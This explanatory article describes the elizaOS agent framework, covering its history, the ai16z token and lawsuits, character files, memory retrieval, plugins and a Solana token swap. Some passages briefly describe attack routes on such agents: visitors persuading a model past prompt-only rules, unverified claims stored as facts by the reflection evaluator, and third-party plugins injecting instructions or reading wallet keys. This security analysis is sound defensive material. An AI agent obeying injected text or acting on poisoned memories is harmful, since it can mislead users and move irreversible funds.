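# The Eliza agent framework: architecture, characters and plugins

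## What Eliza is and how it developed

Eliza, or elizaOS, is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose what to say and do. An Eliza agent runs continuously, answers people on platforms such as Discord, Telegram and X in a fixed persona, keeps records of the people it has talked to, and can hold and spend cryptocurrency. Shaw Walters founded the project in 2024. He and his collaborators write it mainly in TypeScript, a programming language common in web development, and publish it under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and resell the code.

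A minimal agent takes about a dozen lines of code. In the example that elizaOS put on the front page of its code repository in March 2026, the developer imports a class called AgentRuntime, gives it the agent's name, a one-sentence biography and a list of plugins, and starts it. The resulting program, called the runtime, runs one agent and coordinates its parts. Plugins are packages that add abilities, and they supply most of what a user would notice, such as the Discord connection and the wallet. A more developed agent also has a character file that configures its backstory, style and knowledge.

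### Language models, frameworks and wallets

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. It has learned from a large amount of writing which words tend to follow which. The model keeps no record of earlier calls. If a user gave her name yesterday, the model can use it today only if another program saved the name and put it into today's prompt. The model also can't post a message or move money by itself, because it only produces output that another program has to read and act on.

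An agent framework is reusable code that connects a language model to a chat platform. It receives a message from the platform, gathers stored material that seems relevant, builds the prompt, calls the model and carries out the operation selected in the model's answer. Many developers write this code themselves for each bot, but a framework saves them from repeating the work.

A wallet is software that keeps a private key, which is a very large secret number, and uses it to sign transactions on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, with no bank in charge of it, and the coins are entries in that ledger. To move funds, the owner sends the network a transaction, an instruction such as "pay this amount from address A to address B", along with a digital signature made with the private key. The computers on the network check the signature against the address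 but do not check who sent the transaction, so anyone who has the key can move the coins.

Once the network has confirmed a transaction, nobody can in practice cancel it. A cardholder can ask her bank to reverse a charge, but someone who has sent tokens to the wrong address can only hope that the recipient returns them. This matters for an agent because the decision to sign may begin with text that a language model produced after reading messages from strangers. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the developers' paper on the project's design, calls validation and error handling essential for operations that involve money. It also says developers should red-team any agent of this kind, which means attacking it themselves to find its weaknesses.

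### Origins and design principles

Gao and colleagues date Eliza's launch to July 2024. The cryptocurrency venture around it launched on the Solana blockchain on October 24, 2024, under the name ai16z, according to *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026). The venture ran on the Eliza framework and was a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, a body whose members vote with tokens much as shareholders vote with shares. Its promoters pitched it as an investment fund run by AI. Token holders could propose and vote on investments alongside an agent named Marc AIndreessen, a parody of a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm, which goes by a16z, objected to the similar name, and on January 26, 2025, Walters announced that the project would become ElizaOS.

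In the January 2025 paper, the developers had in mind cryptocurrency traders with holdings on several blockchains who wanted to extract useful signals from public ledger data and keep up with influential social media accounts. According to the paper, rule-based programs can automate nearly all of this, but it had been difficult to foresee every case and write a rule for it.

Eliza's first design principle is to put web3 developers first, "web3" being a loose name for applications built on blockchains. Eliza is therefore written in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with declared data types. Web3 applications mostly use one of these two languages, so a developer could add an agent to an existing application with familiar tools. The frameworks that the paper compares with Eliza (LangGraph, AutoGPT and CAMEL) all use Python. Type declarations also help a project with many outside contributors,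 because the compiler can reject a badly formed plugin before anyone runs it. These advantages for developers are no reason to expect a TypeScript agent to answer better, or trade more safely, than a Python one.

The second principle is a modular design. In the version the paper describes, a core runtime connects to a database adapter, a character, a client for each chat platform, and plugins for everything else. Developers can swap any of these components without changing the runtime.

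The third principle is "Roughness is better." With few engineers and a field that changes every month, Gao and colleagues prefer a simple, slightly incomplete solution to a thorough one that is hard to maintain. This is sensible for a small team, but harder to reconcile with their own warning about money, since an incomplete check on a transfer can do far more harm than an incomplete image generator. The paper also acknowledges the gaps this approach left at the time. Eliza had no explicit workflow system for routine jobs, such as a regular summary of several sources, and the paper recommended Dify and Coze for that purpose. Running several agents at once put a growing load on memory and computation, and there was no Python or Rust version.

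### Versions 0.x to 2.x

Eliza has used two version numbering schemes that do not match. Its software packages carry numbers such as 1.0.2, while the project's announcements use "v2" or "v3".

The core package first appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, on December 22, 2024, according to DepScope's *@elizaos/core*. In these 0.x releases, each platform had its own client. The notes that elizaOS published for version 0.1.9, at the end of January 2025, list new clients for Instagram, Telegram accounts and the messaging network XMTP, as well as work on plugins for particular blockchains and access to language models through Amazon and NVIDIA. In an early README, the introductory page of a code repository, elizaOS listed chatbots, business processes, video-game characters and trading as uses, and invited developers to write their own clients. By April 2025, the version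 on npm's *@elizaos/core* page was 0.25.9, apparently one of the last 0.x releases.

The rewrite, called Eliza v2, came out in the last week of May 2025 as versions 1.0.1 and 1.0.2, which elizaOS (2025) told developers had been released in "stealth mode". These versions added a browser interface for talking to agents and faster document retrieval, while the development code also had a single wallet system for several blockchains. Version 1.0.5 followed in the first week of June, and elizaOS (2025) announced that it overhauled the plugin architecture. The core package now held a complete specification of what a plugin is, and the message server had become a separate component. The same announcement mentions a Twitter plugin, where the 0.x design had a Twitter client. Code for a chat platform was now a kind of plugin, so a 0.x client would need rewriting to fit.

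Details of the framework continued to change within the 1.x line. According to elizaOS's *Releases*, version 1.3.0 changed the prompts in the plugin that provides an agent's basic behavior from JSON to XML, both formats for structured text. Version 1.6.5, released in early December 2025, made the project's own cloud service the default source of language models in its command-line tool.

By March 19, 2026, 2.x had reached the test version 2.0.0-alpha.77, according to DepScope. In mid-April elizaOS (2026) still called 1.x the stable line and 2.x a work in progress. That week elizaOS's *Weekly Newsletter* (2026) reported that "v3" was nearing beta. Since 1.x was released as "v2", this "v3" was probably 2.x.

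Version 2.0.3 appears to be the newest release of the framework as a whole, and elizaOS described it in the release notes as a "stable production release". The core package has its own version numbers. After a 2.0 beta of that package was out, the *@elizaos/core@2.0.0-beta.1* page in Snyk's software security database still listed 1.7.2 as the latest version. A developer who installed the package at that point without specifying a version may therefore have received 1.x code, and "the current version of Eliza" in a report from mid-2026 could mean either 1.x or 2.x. By July elizaOS had moved the 0.x and 1.x branches and releases to an archive repository, so a 2025 tutorial that sends readers to the main repository now leads to different software.

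The 2.x period also widened what the name covers. The March 2026 repository included a Python implementation of the core and a Rust one alongside the TypeScript original, which met one of the complaints in the 2025 paper. The README of August 2026 mentions neither language. In it elizaOS describes a TypeScript framework together with a set of products:

- The Eliza app runs on the web, desktops and phones, and covers calendars, reminders, inboxes and health as well as chat. It can operate wallets on Solana and on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. These wallets are non-custodial, meaning that users keep their own keys, and the README specifies "approval boundaries" for wallet operations.
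- Eliza Cloud offers hosting, accounts and access to models. It is optional, and developers can still connect directly to a company that supplies models.
- Eliza-1 is a family of language models that run on the user's own device, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The project based them on Gemma 4, an existing model family. Once the user has downloaded the files, some operations need no network connection.
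- A separate repository holds complete operating systems, based on Linux and Android, for people who want to run a whole device as elizaOS.

This is quite different from a toolkit for trading bots, but the underlying framework has changed less than the list suggests. AgentRuntime is still the central class, and plugins still supply the abilities. In July 2026, elizaOS's *Your Agentic Operating System* page advertised one stream of events for Discord, Telegram, X, web requests and blockchains. This develops the 2025 idea that a developer should write an agent once and attach it to many platforms. The README cautions that what a user can do depends on the device, the plugins, the permissions and the services behind them.

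### The end of the token and the foundation

Until 2026 a company, Eliza Labs, paid some of the developers, while a foundation was responsible for the token. On April 12, 2026, elizaOS (2026) reported that Walters was shutting the company down because the market had worsened, the treasury was running out and revenue had missed its targets. He promised to continue Eliza as a community project. Two days later the project reported that contributions were rising and that an agent was helping to merge changes and clear up old issues. elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026), dated April 24, cites a core developer's assurance that the foundation had money and remained responsible for the token.

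By then Burwick Law had also filed a class action against Walters, Eliza Labs and others, on April 16 in federal court in New York. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the complaint alleged that the project had marketed ai16z as a fund controlled by an autonomous agent when Walters and other insiders controlled it, and that exchanging the old token for a new one had diluted existing holders. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project could not afford to fight it.

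On August 4 Walters announced a settlement. He said the remaining treasury and all other available funds had gone to the group of token holders whom Burwick represented, the foundation was winding down, and there would be no further support for the token. "The token is dead. Completely," he wrote, adding that he would never launch another one for Eliza. Castro found no public record of the terms beyond Walters's account, and Burwick had issued no statement as of August 5. The settlement leaves the complaint's central allegation unresolved, at least on the public record.

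Work on the software was to continue. On the same day, Walters opened a program that pays contributors from a pool of $10,000 a month and said that the team was raising capital. It was unclear whether a new legal entity was behind that effort. Either way, the MIT license lets anyone keep using and changing the existing code. Maintenance is less certain, because a program that handles private keys needs people to find and fix its flaws for as long as anyone runs it, and it is hard to say how far the pool will go toward funding that work.

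### What code, deployments and tests can establish

Reading Eliza's code cannot settle the allegation that people were running ai16z, which the project sold as an autonomous fund. The code can show that an agent is able to choose a trade and sign it with no person involved, but not that anyone let an agent do so. The same limit applies to safeguards. Gao and colleagues print a token-swap operation that stops when a trust score falls below a minimum. This confirms that the developers designed such a check, but not that the score picks out bad trades or that a particular live agent used it.

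Deployed agents show how people used the framework, including in ways its developers never planned, but they are poor evidence of how well it works. An operator can edit posts or approve trades without the public knowing, and agents that fail quietly go unreported. The adoption figures in the 2025 paper are also poor evidence of performance, because they rest on partnership announcements and the partners' combined market value, which mainly indicate who wanted to be associated with Eliza.

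In a controlled test, researchers give an agent the same task or attack many times, change one thing, and compare the results. This is the best way to find out whether a particular defense works or a particular weakness is real. The result is specific to the version, language model and settings tested, and it may not hold for the next release because Eliza has changed so quickly. A successful laboratory attack also doesn't show how often thieves attempt it. Finding that out requires studying deployed agents and relying on whatever their operators are willing to disclose.

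## How an Eliza agent handles a message

Suppose a bicycle workshop runs an Eliza agent, Marlow, on its Discord server. Dana, a member, writes in the channel #rides: "Marlow, can I bring my touring bike in on Sunday? And please follow this channel, we're planning the spring ride here." A few seconds later, Marlow replies that the workshop is open on Sunday from 10 to 4 and starts following the channel. To do this, the runtime calls a language model at least twice, first to decide whether to answer and then to decide what to answer, and uses ordinary code for nearly everything else.

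### The character file

The runtime loads Marlow's character file at startup. Most fields become text in the prompt, and the rest configure the software. None of them change the language model. The table shows what Marlow's file might contain. The last column follows elizaOS's *Personality and Behavior* and, for lore and settings, elizaOS's *Character Files*, which covers version 0.25.9.

| Field | Marlow's entry | What it does |
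|---|---|---|
| system | "You are Marlow. You help members of a bicycle workshop." | Gives the model its base instruction |
| bio | Ten short lines, such as "Once rode from Oslo to Naples" | Fills out the agent's identity |
| lore (0.x) | "Still owns the bell from a first bicycle" | Adds backstory |
| adjectives | patient, dry | Describe the agent's manner |
| topics | gears, touring routes | Name the subjects it engages with |
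| style | all: "Use plain words"; chat: "Keep it short"; post: "No hashtags" | "all" applies to every response, "chat" to conversations, "post" to social media posts |
| messageExamples | A sample conversation about a flat tire | Shows the model how the agent talks |
| postExamples | "Oil your chain. It's cheaper than a new one." | Shows the model how the agent posts |
| knowledge | "The workshop opens on weekends from 10 to 4" | Supplies facts, or points to files of them |
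| settings | Model name, temperature, voice | Configures the software (temperature controls how varied the model's wording is) |

In 0.x releases, the framework inserts character fields into the prompt by plain text substitution. A template contains placeholders such as `{{bio}}`, and a function in elizaOS's *Core Package* replaces each one with the matching entry of the state. If no entry matches, the function inserts an empty string, so a misspelled placeholder disappears without an error. Later versions keep the placeholders, but a provider named CHARACTER supplies much of the persona text. Developers can also put their own templates in the character file.

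Early versions put a random selection of the character's bio statements into each prompt to vary the responses, according to ai16z's *Character Files*, the project's early guide. The community notes *character.json* give the number as five per response, with lore drawn in much the same way. According to the notes, the randomness keeps the agent out of a "local minima", an optimization term for a point where a search gets stuck. Here it seems to mean that the same backstory keeps prompting the same remarks.

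If Marlow has ten bio lines and each is equally likely to be sampled, any given line is missing from half of the prompts, so a rule such as "never promise a repair date" belongs in system or style. The runtime may no longer sample the bio, however. According to *Personality and Behavior*, it appends every line, but elizaOS's *State and Providers Guide*, which helps developers move plugins to a newer interface, still describes the bio as a string or a selection from a list.

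Version 0.25.9 required fields for the model provider and clients, along with the name, bio, style, plugins and settings. The later schema, set out in elizaOS's *Character Interface*, requires only name and bio. Plugins replace the model provider and client fields, so `"modelProvider": "openai"` becomes an entry for the OpenAI plugin, and the Discord client becomes the Discord plugin. In messageExamples, the speaker label changed from "user" to "name".

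The later schema has no lore field and no direct replacement for it. In the 0.x documentation, elizaOS's *Overview* distinguished lore, the character's history, from knowledge, the facts an agent can use. Someone updating an old character would now put that history in bio. This changes little, because the model received both bio and lore as background text.

### From arrival to the decision to answer

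The Discord connector converts Dana's message to a common format. Messages from every platform then go through the same function, according to elizaOS's *Message Handlers*.

The runtime then stores the message, decides whether to respond, composes the state, calls the model, carries out the chosen actions and runs the evaluators, as the code listings in elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* show. A diagram in elizaOS's *Core Runtime* instead puts response generation last, after the actions and the evaluators, but on the same page processActions, the function that runs the actions, takes existing responses as input. The listings are written for XML output from the model, a format the plugin for basic behavior adopted in version 1.3.0, so the order should hold for 1.3.0 and later 1.x releases. The 0.x version of processActions also takes finished responses, which suggests that the model call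 came before the actions there too.

When Dana's message arrives, the runtime first checks that Marlow didn't write it, since an agent that answered its own posts could go on forever. It then saves the message with an embedding. It does this before the agent decides whether to reply, so Marlow's database also stores messages from conversations the agent never joined. In the development code described in elizaOS's *Design decisions and rationale*, an operator can turn saving off or restrict it to listed sources.

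If someone has muted Marlow in the channel, the code drops any message that doesn't contain the agent's name. It matches those letters anywhere in the text, so a message containing "also" would get past the mute for an agent named Al. In a shared channel such as #rides, the runtime then sends the persona and the recent conversation to a smaller language model, which returns the name of an action. If that name is IGNORE or NONE, Marlow doesn't reply. Direct messages skip this check and always go on to a response.

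### Providers and state

Providers supply information for the prompt, such as today's date or who a person is. In elizaOS's *Complete Developer Guide*, a provider has a name, a description, a position number and a `get` function. This function returns text for the prompt, values for placeholders and data for other code. The `composeState` function calls the providers and merges their results into a state with the same three parts.

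TIME, a built-in provider, supplies the date and time, which the model needs to work out which Sunday Dana means. FACTS supplies things the agent has stored, perhaps that Dana rides a touring bike. Despite its name, ANXIETY supplies writing tips for the type of channel, according to the project's design notes, though the developer guide describes it as the agent's emotional state and stress levels. The tips for a group channel include being brief and staying out of conversations when in doubt, and the code picks three at random each time. According to elizaOS, the message code requested ANXIETY before the provider existed, and the request did nothing.

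By default, composeState runs all providers except those their developers have marked as private or dynamic, in order of position number from lowest to highest. A caller can also add providers by name or run only the ones it lists, according to elizaOS's *State Management*. Leaving out unneeded providers saves space in the prompt. For example, a conversation about the weather doesn't need a provider of spare-part prices.

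In the development code, each provider has 30 seconds to return a result. If it fails, the runtime continues with an empty result, on the reasoning that an incomplete answer is usually better than none. That is reasonable for small talk, but if Marlow got its opening hours from an online calendar and the calendar hung, the model would still have to reply to Dana and might guess the hours.

### Memory and retrieval

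The stored record of Dana's message identifies who wrote it, where, and what it contained. In elizaOS's *Memory and State*, the main fields are:

- **entityId** identifies the author, Dana.
- **roomId** identifies the conversation, the channel #rides.
- **worldId** identifies the wider setting, the workshop's Discord server. On Telegram, a chat is a room and a group is a world.
- **content** holds the text, any actions that go with it and a link to the message it answers.
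- **embedding** holds the list of numbers for the text's meaning. The list has 768 numbers with the default local model in elizaOS's *Memory*, and 1,536 in the OpenAI setup that elizaOS's *Memory Management* gives for 0.x.

The simplest way to retrieve memories is by recency. The runtime takes the latest messages in the room, 32 by default, though the developer guide's sample configuration sets 20. If the members of #rides write 40 messages about tires after Dana's question, the question falls outside the default window.

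Retrieval by similarity can still find it. The runtime makes an embedding of the new text and compares it with stored embeddings by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, suppose a query has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and two stored memories have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score equals the numerator. The first memory scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60. With a threshold of 0.75, the runtime keeps only the first.

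The threshold varies across the documentation. It is 0.8 by default in the 0.x core package, 0.75 in a later sample and 0.7 by default in the search function listed in an elizaOS developer reference. A high score means that two texts are about similar things, not that either is true. A search for Dana's question would probably return both "The workshop opens on Sundays" and "The workshop no longer opens on Sundays". Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so elizaOS tells 0.x users to delete the database before switching embedding models.

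By default, Eliza 0.25.9 adds every knowledge string in the character file to every prompt, without a search. This is reliable for one line, such as Marlow's opening hours, but wasteful for a 200-page repair manual. For the manual, the developer turns on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) by setting `ragKnowledge` to true. The runtime then splits the document into chunks, makes an embedding of each and retrieves the ones that resemble the current message. The default mode processes only strings, so if a developer lists a file but forgets the setting, the file's contents never reach the prompt.

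Chunking can also fail by splitting an instruction across two chunks. A sample configuration in *Memory* uses chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an overlap of 64 tokens between neighboring chunks. It also combines similarity of meaning (weighted 0.6) with word matching (weighted 0.4). Word matching should help when Dana asks about an exact part number, which an embedding may represent poorly.

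Whether an agent can use a memory from another room depends on how it retrieves the memory. The recent-message window covers only one room, and so does similarity search in 0.x, where the caller has to supply a room. The later reference also requires a room, but the function signature in *Memory and State* makes it optional, so some 1.x versions may allow a search across rooms. A request for everything by one entity has no room filter, so it can bring Dana's remarks in #rides into a private chat. The provider of recent messages also fetches a separate list of "recent interactions", which appears to be another way to bring in memories from other rooms. Knowledge from the character file is available in any room, and a file marked as shared is also available to other agents.

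Eliza maps both Discord and Telegram users to entities, but that mapping doesn't make Dana's two accounts the same entity. Unless other code links them, a search by entity finds only one account's messages. Character knowledge belongs to the agent, so it is available whichever account Dana uses.

Some memory features in the documentation are only sketches. A memory record has a user and a type in elizaOS's *Memory & State*, but an entity and a world in *Memory and State*. One sample, which trims the conversation to 4,000 tokens, passes a list of memories to composeState, although that function takes a single message. Another gives memories a "half-life" of one week, but its formula leaves 37% of a memory's weight after a week instead of 50%. Samples like these are poor evidence of what the runtime does. One of them deletes messages automatically after 30 days, but an operator should not rely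 on that happening.

### The model's answer and the actions

Once the state is complete, the runtime fills in the main template and sends it to a larger model. The model must return labeled fields containing a thought, a list of actions, a list of any further providers to use, and the text of a reply. For Dana, the actions would be REPLY and FOLLOW_ROOM. If the thought or the actions are missing, the runtime calls the model again, up to three times. It checks only the form of the answer, so a reply with the wrong opening hours passes.

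The runtime then checks whether a newer message has arrived in the room. If so, it discards the answer by default to avoid sending a stale reply. In the listing, the code tracks the latest message for each room, not each person, so Dana could lose her answer if someone else posts in #rides. The development code lets operators keep every reply, and elizaOS gives the example of an investment agent whose users often send a second question before it has answered the first.

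An answer with REPLY as its only action and no further providers is "simple", and the runtime sends its text straight to Discord. Dana's request needs two actions, so it goes to processActions. An action, as elizaOS defines it for developers, has these parts:

- **name** is the label that the model writes to choose the action, such as FOLLOW_ROOM.
- **similes** are alternative names. GENERATE_IMAGE, for example, also goes by CREATE_IMAGE.
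- **description** tells the model what the action is for, often with example conversations alongside.
- **validate** is a function that returns true or false, depending on whether the action is available in the current situation.
- **handler** is the function that does the work. To send a message, it calls another function, the callback, and if it never does so the user sees nothing.

elizaOS's *Custom Actions* includes the handler for REPLY, which imports the tools for building a prompt and reading a model's answer. So when a response has several actions, the wording Dana sees probably comes from another model call. This may be why response generation is the last step in the *Core Runtime* diagram. When actions run in sequence, elizaOS passes each one the results of those before it, so a reply could use the results of an earlier search.

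A developer can set a firm limit in the validate function, but the limit is only as strict as the function's code. For REPLY, validate always returns true. For the image generator in the 0.x documentation, it checks that two access keys are present but does not check who is asking. If the workshop wants only staff to change Marlow's settings, a style rule such as "only obey staff" leaves the decision to the model, which a persistent visitor may persuade to ignore the rule. A check of the user's role in validate does not depend on the model's judgment. For high-stakes actions, the developer can repeat the check in the handler so that it also applies when the action runs.

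### Evaluation

After sending the reply, the runtime moves on to the evaluators. In 0.x, an evaluator has a name, similes, validate and handler functions, and an optional `alwaysRun` flag. Its code resembles an action's, but the model does not choose it as part of a reply. The main built-in example, REFLECTION, has a language model review the conversation and return a comment on how it went, a list of facts and a list of relationships between the people involved. It doesn't run after every message. According to elizaOS, it waits until the message count exceeds a quarter of the conversation window, or eight messages with the default of 32.

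From the exchange in #rides, REFLECTION might record that Dana owns a touring bike. The model labels each entry as a fact, opinion or status and marks whether the agent already knew it. If Dana had written "the treasurer says members get free tires", the model might store that as a fact too, and FACTS could later include it in the model's prompt as something the agent knows. Attackers can exploit this because the format doesn't require evidence.

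More recent versions also have evaluators that run before the agent handles a message. According to elizaOS's *Message Service*, which seems to describe 2.x, they run before the message is stored, so they can stop it from becoming a memory. elizaOS's example is a spam filter that blocks any message containing "buy now", "click here" or "limited time", which would catch crude advertising but not a plausible lie.

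## Plugins for chat platforms, language models and blockchains

Marlow's reply to Dana depends on several plugins: one for Discord, one for the language model and one for the database. In 1.x and 2.x, a plugin is a TypeScript object that lists the parts it adds to the runtime. If the workshop wanted Marlow to take repair bookings, a developer could write this:

```typescript
export const repairPlugin: Plugin = {
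  name: "plugin-repairs",
  description: "Books bicycle repairs",
  actions: [bookRepair],
  providers: [freeSlots],
  dependencies: ["@elizaos/plugin-sql"],
  priority: 50
};
```

The developer defines the action `bookRepair` and the provider `freeSlots` elsewhere in the package. Mintlify's *Plugin Interface* requires only the name and description. The optional fields include evaluators, services, a database adapter, functions that call language models, and routes, which are web addresses where other programs can reach the agent.

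### Registration and load order

According to elizaOS, the runtime finds each package at startup, imports it, checks that the plugin object has the expected structure, and sorts the plugins by dependencies and priority numbers. A function called `registerPlugin` then copies each plugin's components into the runtime's own lists. elizaOS's *Plugin Internals* gives the order as the database adapter first, then actions, evaluators, providers, model functions, routes, event handlers and finally services, which wait if the runtime is still starting. Once `bookRepair` is in the list of actions, the model can choose it as it does REPLY.

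A plugin can also have an `init` function for its own setup. The registration sequence runs `init` before adding the plugin's parts, but the code in elizaOS's *Core Runtime* adds the parts first. If the parts are added first and `init` then fails because a password is missing, the `bookRepair` action could remain available without the setup it needs. A cautious developer would therefore also check for the password in the action.

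*Core Runtime* also gives the load order for whole groups of plugins:

| Group | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | -100 | The SQL plugin |
| Model providers | -50 | The OpenAI plugin |
| Core plugins | 0 | The plugin for basic behavior |
| Features | 50 | The repair plugin |
| Platforms | 100 | The Discord plugin |

elizaOS explains this only as "dependency order", but Dana's message shows why it makes sense. If the Discord plugin loaded first, her question could arrive before Marlow had a database to store it in or a model to answer it. With platforms last, the agent goes online when everything it needs is in place.

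### The registry and other people's code

In 0.x, a developer added a plugin to the project's dependencies and named it in the character file, as elizaOS showed in an early README. In 2.x, the command `eliza plugins install telegram` fetches a package through a public registry, a plugin catalog that the runtime can search.

elizaOS's *Plugin Registry* divides the catalog into built-in packages, which come from the project's own repository, and third-party packages, which carry only community support. An outside developer publishes the package on npm and then asks the project to add a small file with its name, repository and description. Package names that begin with `@elizaos/` are reserved for the project, according to elizaOS's *Plugin Registry Guide*, which makes it harder for a stranger's package to pass as an official one.

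The review offers limited protection. According to elizaOS's *Publish a Plugin*, a core team member handles the listing request, but by then the package is already on npm, where anyone can install it. elizaOS's *Plugin Publishing Guide* warns developers about missing logos and names that don't start with "plugin-", which are matters of form. The 2.x registry also looks up the newest npm version each time it rebuilds its catalog, so an author can release new code, which the original review didn't cover, without making a new request.

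Installing a plugin means running its author's code with much the same access as the runtime. The runtime passes itself to the plugin's functions, which can use it to read settings, search memories and send messages. A weather plugin could read Marlow's private conversations, or add a provider that puts its author's instructions into every prompt. If the operator keeps a wallet key in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands to a program), code anywhere in the same process can usually read that too, without going through the language model. An operator who needs a stranger's plugin can read its code, lock the version number so that updates aren't installed unnoticed, and run it in an agent that has no wallet.

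### Connectors for Discord, Telegram and X

When Dana writes in #rides, Discord sends the connector an event in Discord's own format. The connector picks out the author, channel and server and calls `ensureConnection`, which makes sure the database has an entity, a room and a world for them. In elizaOS's Discord example, this call also stores the person's roles on the server, such as "member" or "admin", so an action could later check whether Dana is on the staff. The connector then builds a message record with the source "discord" and passes it to the runtime. A Telegram connector does the same with Telegram's users and chats, and an X connector with posts and replies.

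An ordinary reply goes back through the callback that came with the message. If Marlow needs to write first, perhaps to remind Dana about the spring ride, there is no callback to use, so each connector also registers a send handler under its source name. Other code calls `sendMessageToTarget` with "discord", a channel number and the text, and the runtime passes these to Discord's handler, which posts the message. The code for the reminder can be the same on Telegram, although each connector still has to handle its platform's differences, such as the length limit on X.

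Scheduled posts on X also start without an incoming message. A background service waits for a random time within limits set by the operator, prompts the model for a post in the character's style and publishes it. With limits of 90 and 180 minutes, the average wait is 135 minutes, so the agent posts about eleven times a day. The random wait makes the timing less mechanical. The operator has to decide whether anyone should read the posts before they are published.

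The early 0.x client for X logged in with the account's username and password, as a person does in a browser. Developers didn't have to apply for access to the official API, the interface that X provides for other companies' software. However, they had to keep the account password with the agent, and a change to the login page could lock the agent out. Later versions use the official API, with keys that X issues and can revoke. According to elizaOS, this plugin supports posting, replies and timelines.

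X also decides which accounts may stay on the platform. In June 2025 it suspended the accounts of Eliza Labs and Shaw Walters, who sued X Corp. in federal court in San Francisco on August 27. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), they alleged that X had obtained technical information from them, launched copycat AI products and removed their accounts. They also said that in the weeks before the suspension X had pressed them to buy an enterprise license for $50,000 a month, and that they had declined. CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* adds that the company was already paying X more than $20,000 a year and that it sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolization.

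The court never decided whether any of this was true. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reported that a California judge sent the case to Texas in October because X's terms of service specify where users must sue. In December the two sides agreed to drop all claims. The Texas court then dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, which bars Eliza Labs from bringing them again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). By August 2026 Walters was posting on X again, and he announced the end of the token there that month.

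The dispute shows a limit of the plugin design. An operator can easily replace the X plugin with one for another platform, but the agent's followers and public history stay on X.

### Access to language models

In 0.x, the core package contained the code to reach the model provider named in the character file. In 1.x and 2.x, that code is in plugins. A model plugin registers a function, called a handler, for each type of model it can supply. One handler might produce text with a small, cheap model, another with a large one, and a third might make embeddings. To decide whether Marlow should answer, the runtime requests a small text model without having to specify which company runs it.

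An operator can combine model providers. Anthropic, for example, offers no embedding model, so an agent that writes with Claude needs another plugin for memory search. If two plugins offer the same model type, the runtime uses the handler with the higher priority unless the calling code specifies a plugin. According to *Plugin Internals*, the runtime takes this number from the plugin's `priority` field, which also sets the load order. Raising it to make a model the preferred one therefore makes its plugin load later.

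A newly installed plugin can also switch the embedding model without the operator intending it, if its embedding handler has a higher priority. New messages then get embeddings that don't match the stored ones. Marlow would still reply in good English, so the operator might not notice that it had stopped finding older memories.

A local model runs on the operator's own computer, so conversations stay on the machine. The operator pays for hardware and electricity instead of a fee for each call. Local models are usually less capable, since a model that fits on a laptop is smaller than those in a data center, and they may choose the wrong action more often. The August 2026 elizaOS README describes a plugin that detects the hardware and supplies local text, speech, vision, image and embedding models. The operator can route each capability separately, for example computing embeddings locally and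 sending difficult questions to a company's model.

### A token swap on Solana

Suppose another agent, Tilda, has a Solana wallet holding 10 SOL, the network's own coin. Tilda's operator writes, "Swap 2 SOL for USDC." USDC is a token designed to stay worth one US dollar. Gao and colleagues use a swap like this to show how the parts of a 0.x plugin work together.

The wallet provider puts Tilda's address and balances into the prompt, and the token provider adds market data. The model compares the request with the available actions and chooses EXECUTE_SWAP. The action's handler has to turn the request into exact values for the token to sell, the token to buy, and the amount.

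Each step can introduce mistakes that a chat reply wouldn't have. Anyone can create a Solana token and call it USDC, so the handler needs the token's mint address, a long string that identifies one token. The network records amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit. One SOL has a billion of these units and one USDC has a million, so 2 SOL becomes 2,000,000,000. A program that used the USDC scale for SOL would be off by a factor of a thousand.

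An agent can also decide for itself how much to buy. In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, there are different buy amounts for low, medium and high conviction, meaning how strong the case for the token seems. A larger purchase also gets a worse price. Many tokens trade against a pool that holds two assets and keeps the product of their quantities constant. If the pool holds x dollars' worth of SOL and the agent adds d dollars' worth, the average price it pays, ignoring fees, is the starting price multiplied by

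(x + d) / x

If a pool holds $100,000 on each side and the three amounts are 1%, 5% and 10% of its total value ($2,000, $10,000 and $20,000), the agent pays 2%, 10% and 20% above the starting price. At high conviction, the token has to rise 20% to justify the purchase, and conviction is only a judgment by a model or by someone recommending the token.

The trust score is meant to stop bad purchases. The plugin's package page, published by elizaOS in March 2025, lists a changing trust score for each token, a risk assessment for each trade, a record of past performance and a simulation mode that trades without real money. A token that passes the minimum score in Gao and colleagues' code may still be a bad purchase, because a score that draws on past performance could be high for a token whose promoters have pushed up the price. The printed code is abridged, so an operator who relies on this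 check should confirm that the handler in the installed version includes it.

If the swap goes ahead, the plugin requests a quote from Jupiter, a service that compares prices across Solana exchanges. At $150 per SOL, 2 SOL would bring about 300 USDC. The price can move before the trade executes, so the request includes a slippage limit, the largest shortfall from the quote that the trader will accept. With a limit of 1%, the transaction fails if it would return less than 297 USDC. The limit doesn't protect traders from the effect of their own large purchase on the price, because the quote already includes that effect.

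The plugin then signs the transaction with Tilda's private key, without checking whether the swap is a mistake, and sends it to a computer on the Solana network. After the network confirms the transaction, the handler reports its signature, which anyone can look up on the public ledger.

Later versions of the Solana plugin instead use one service to hold the network connection, the key and a cache of recent data so that the actions can share them, according to elizaOS's *Complete Documentation* for the plugin. The plugin still swaps tokens through Jupiter, and it can also send them to any address. The transfer action is the more direct target for a thief, because a swap leaves its proceeds in the agent's wallet.

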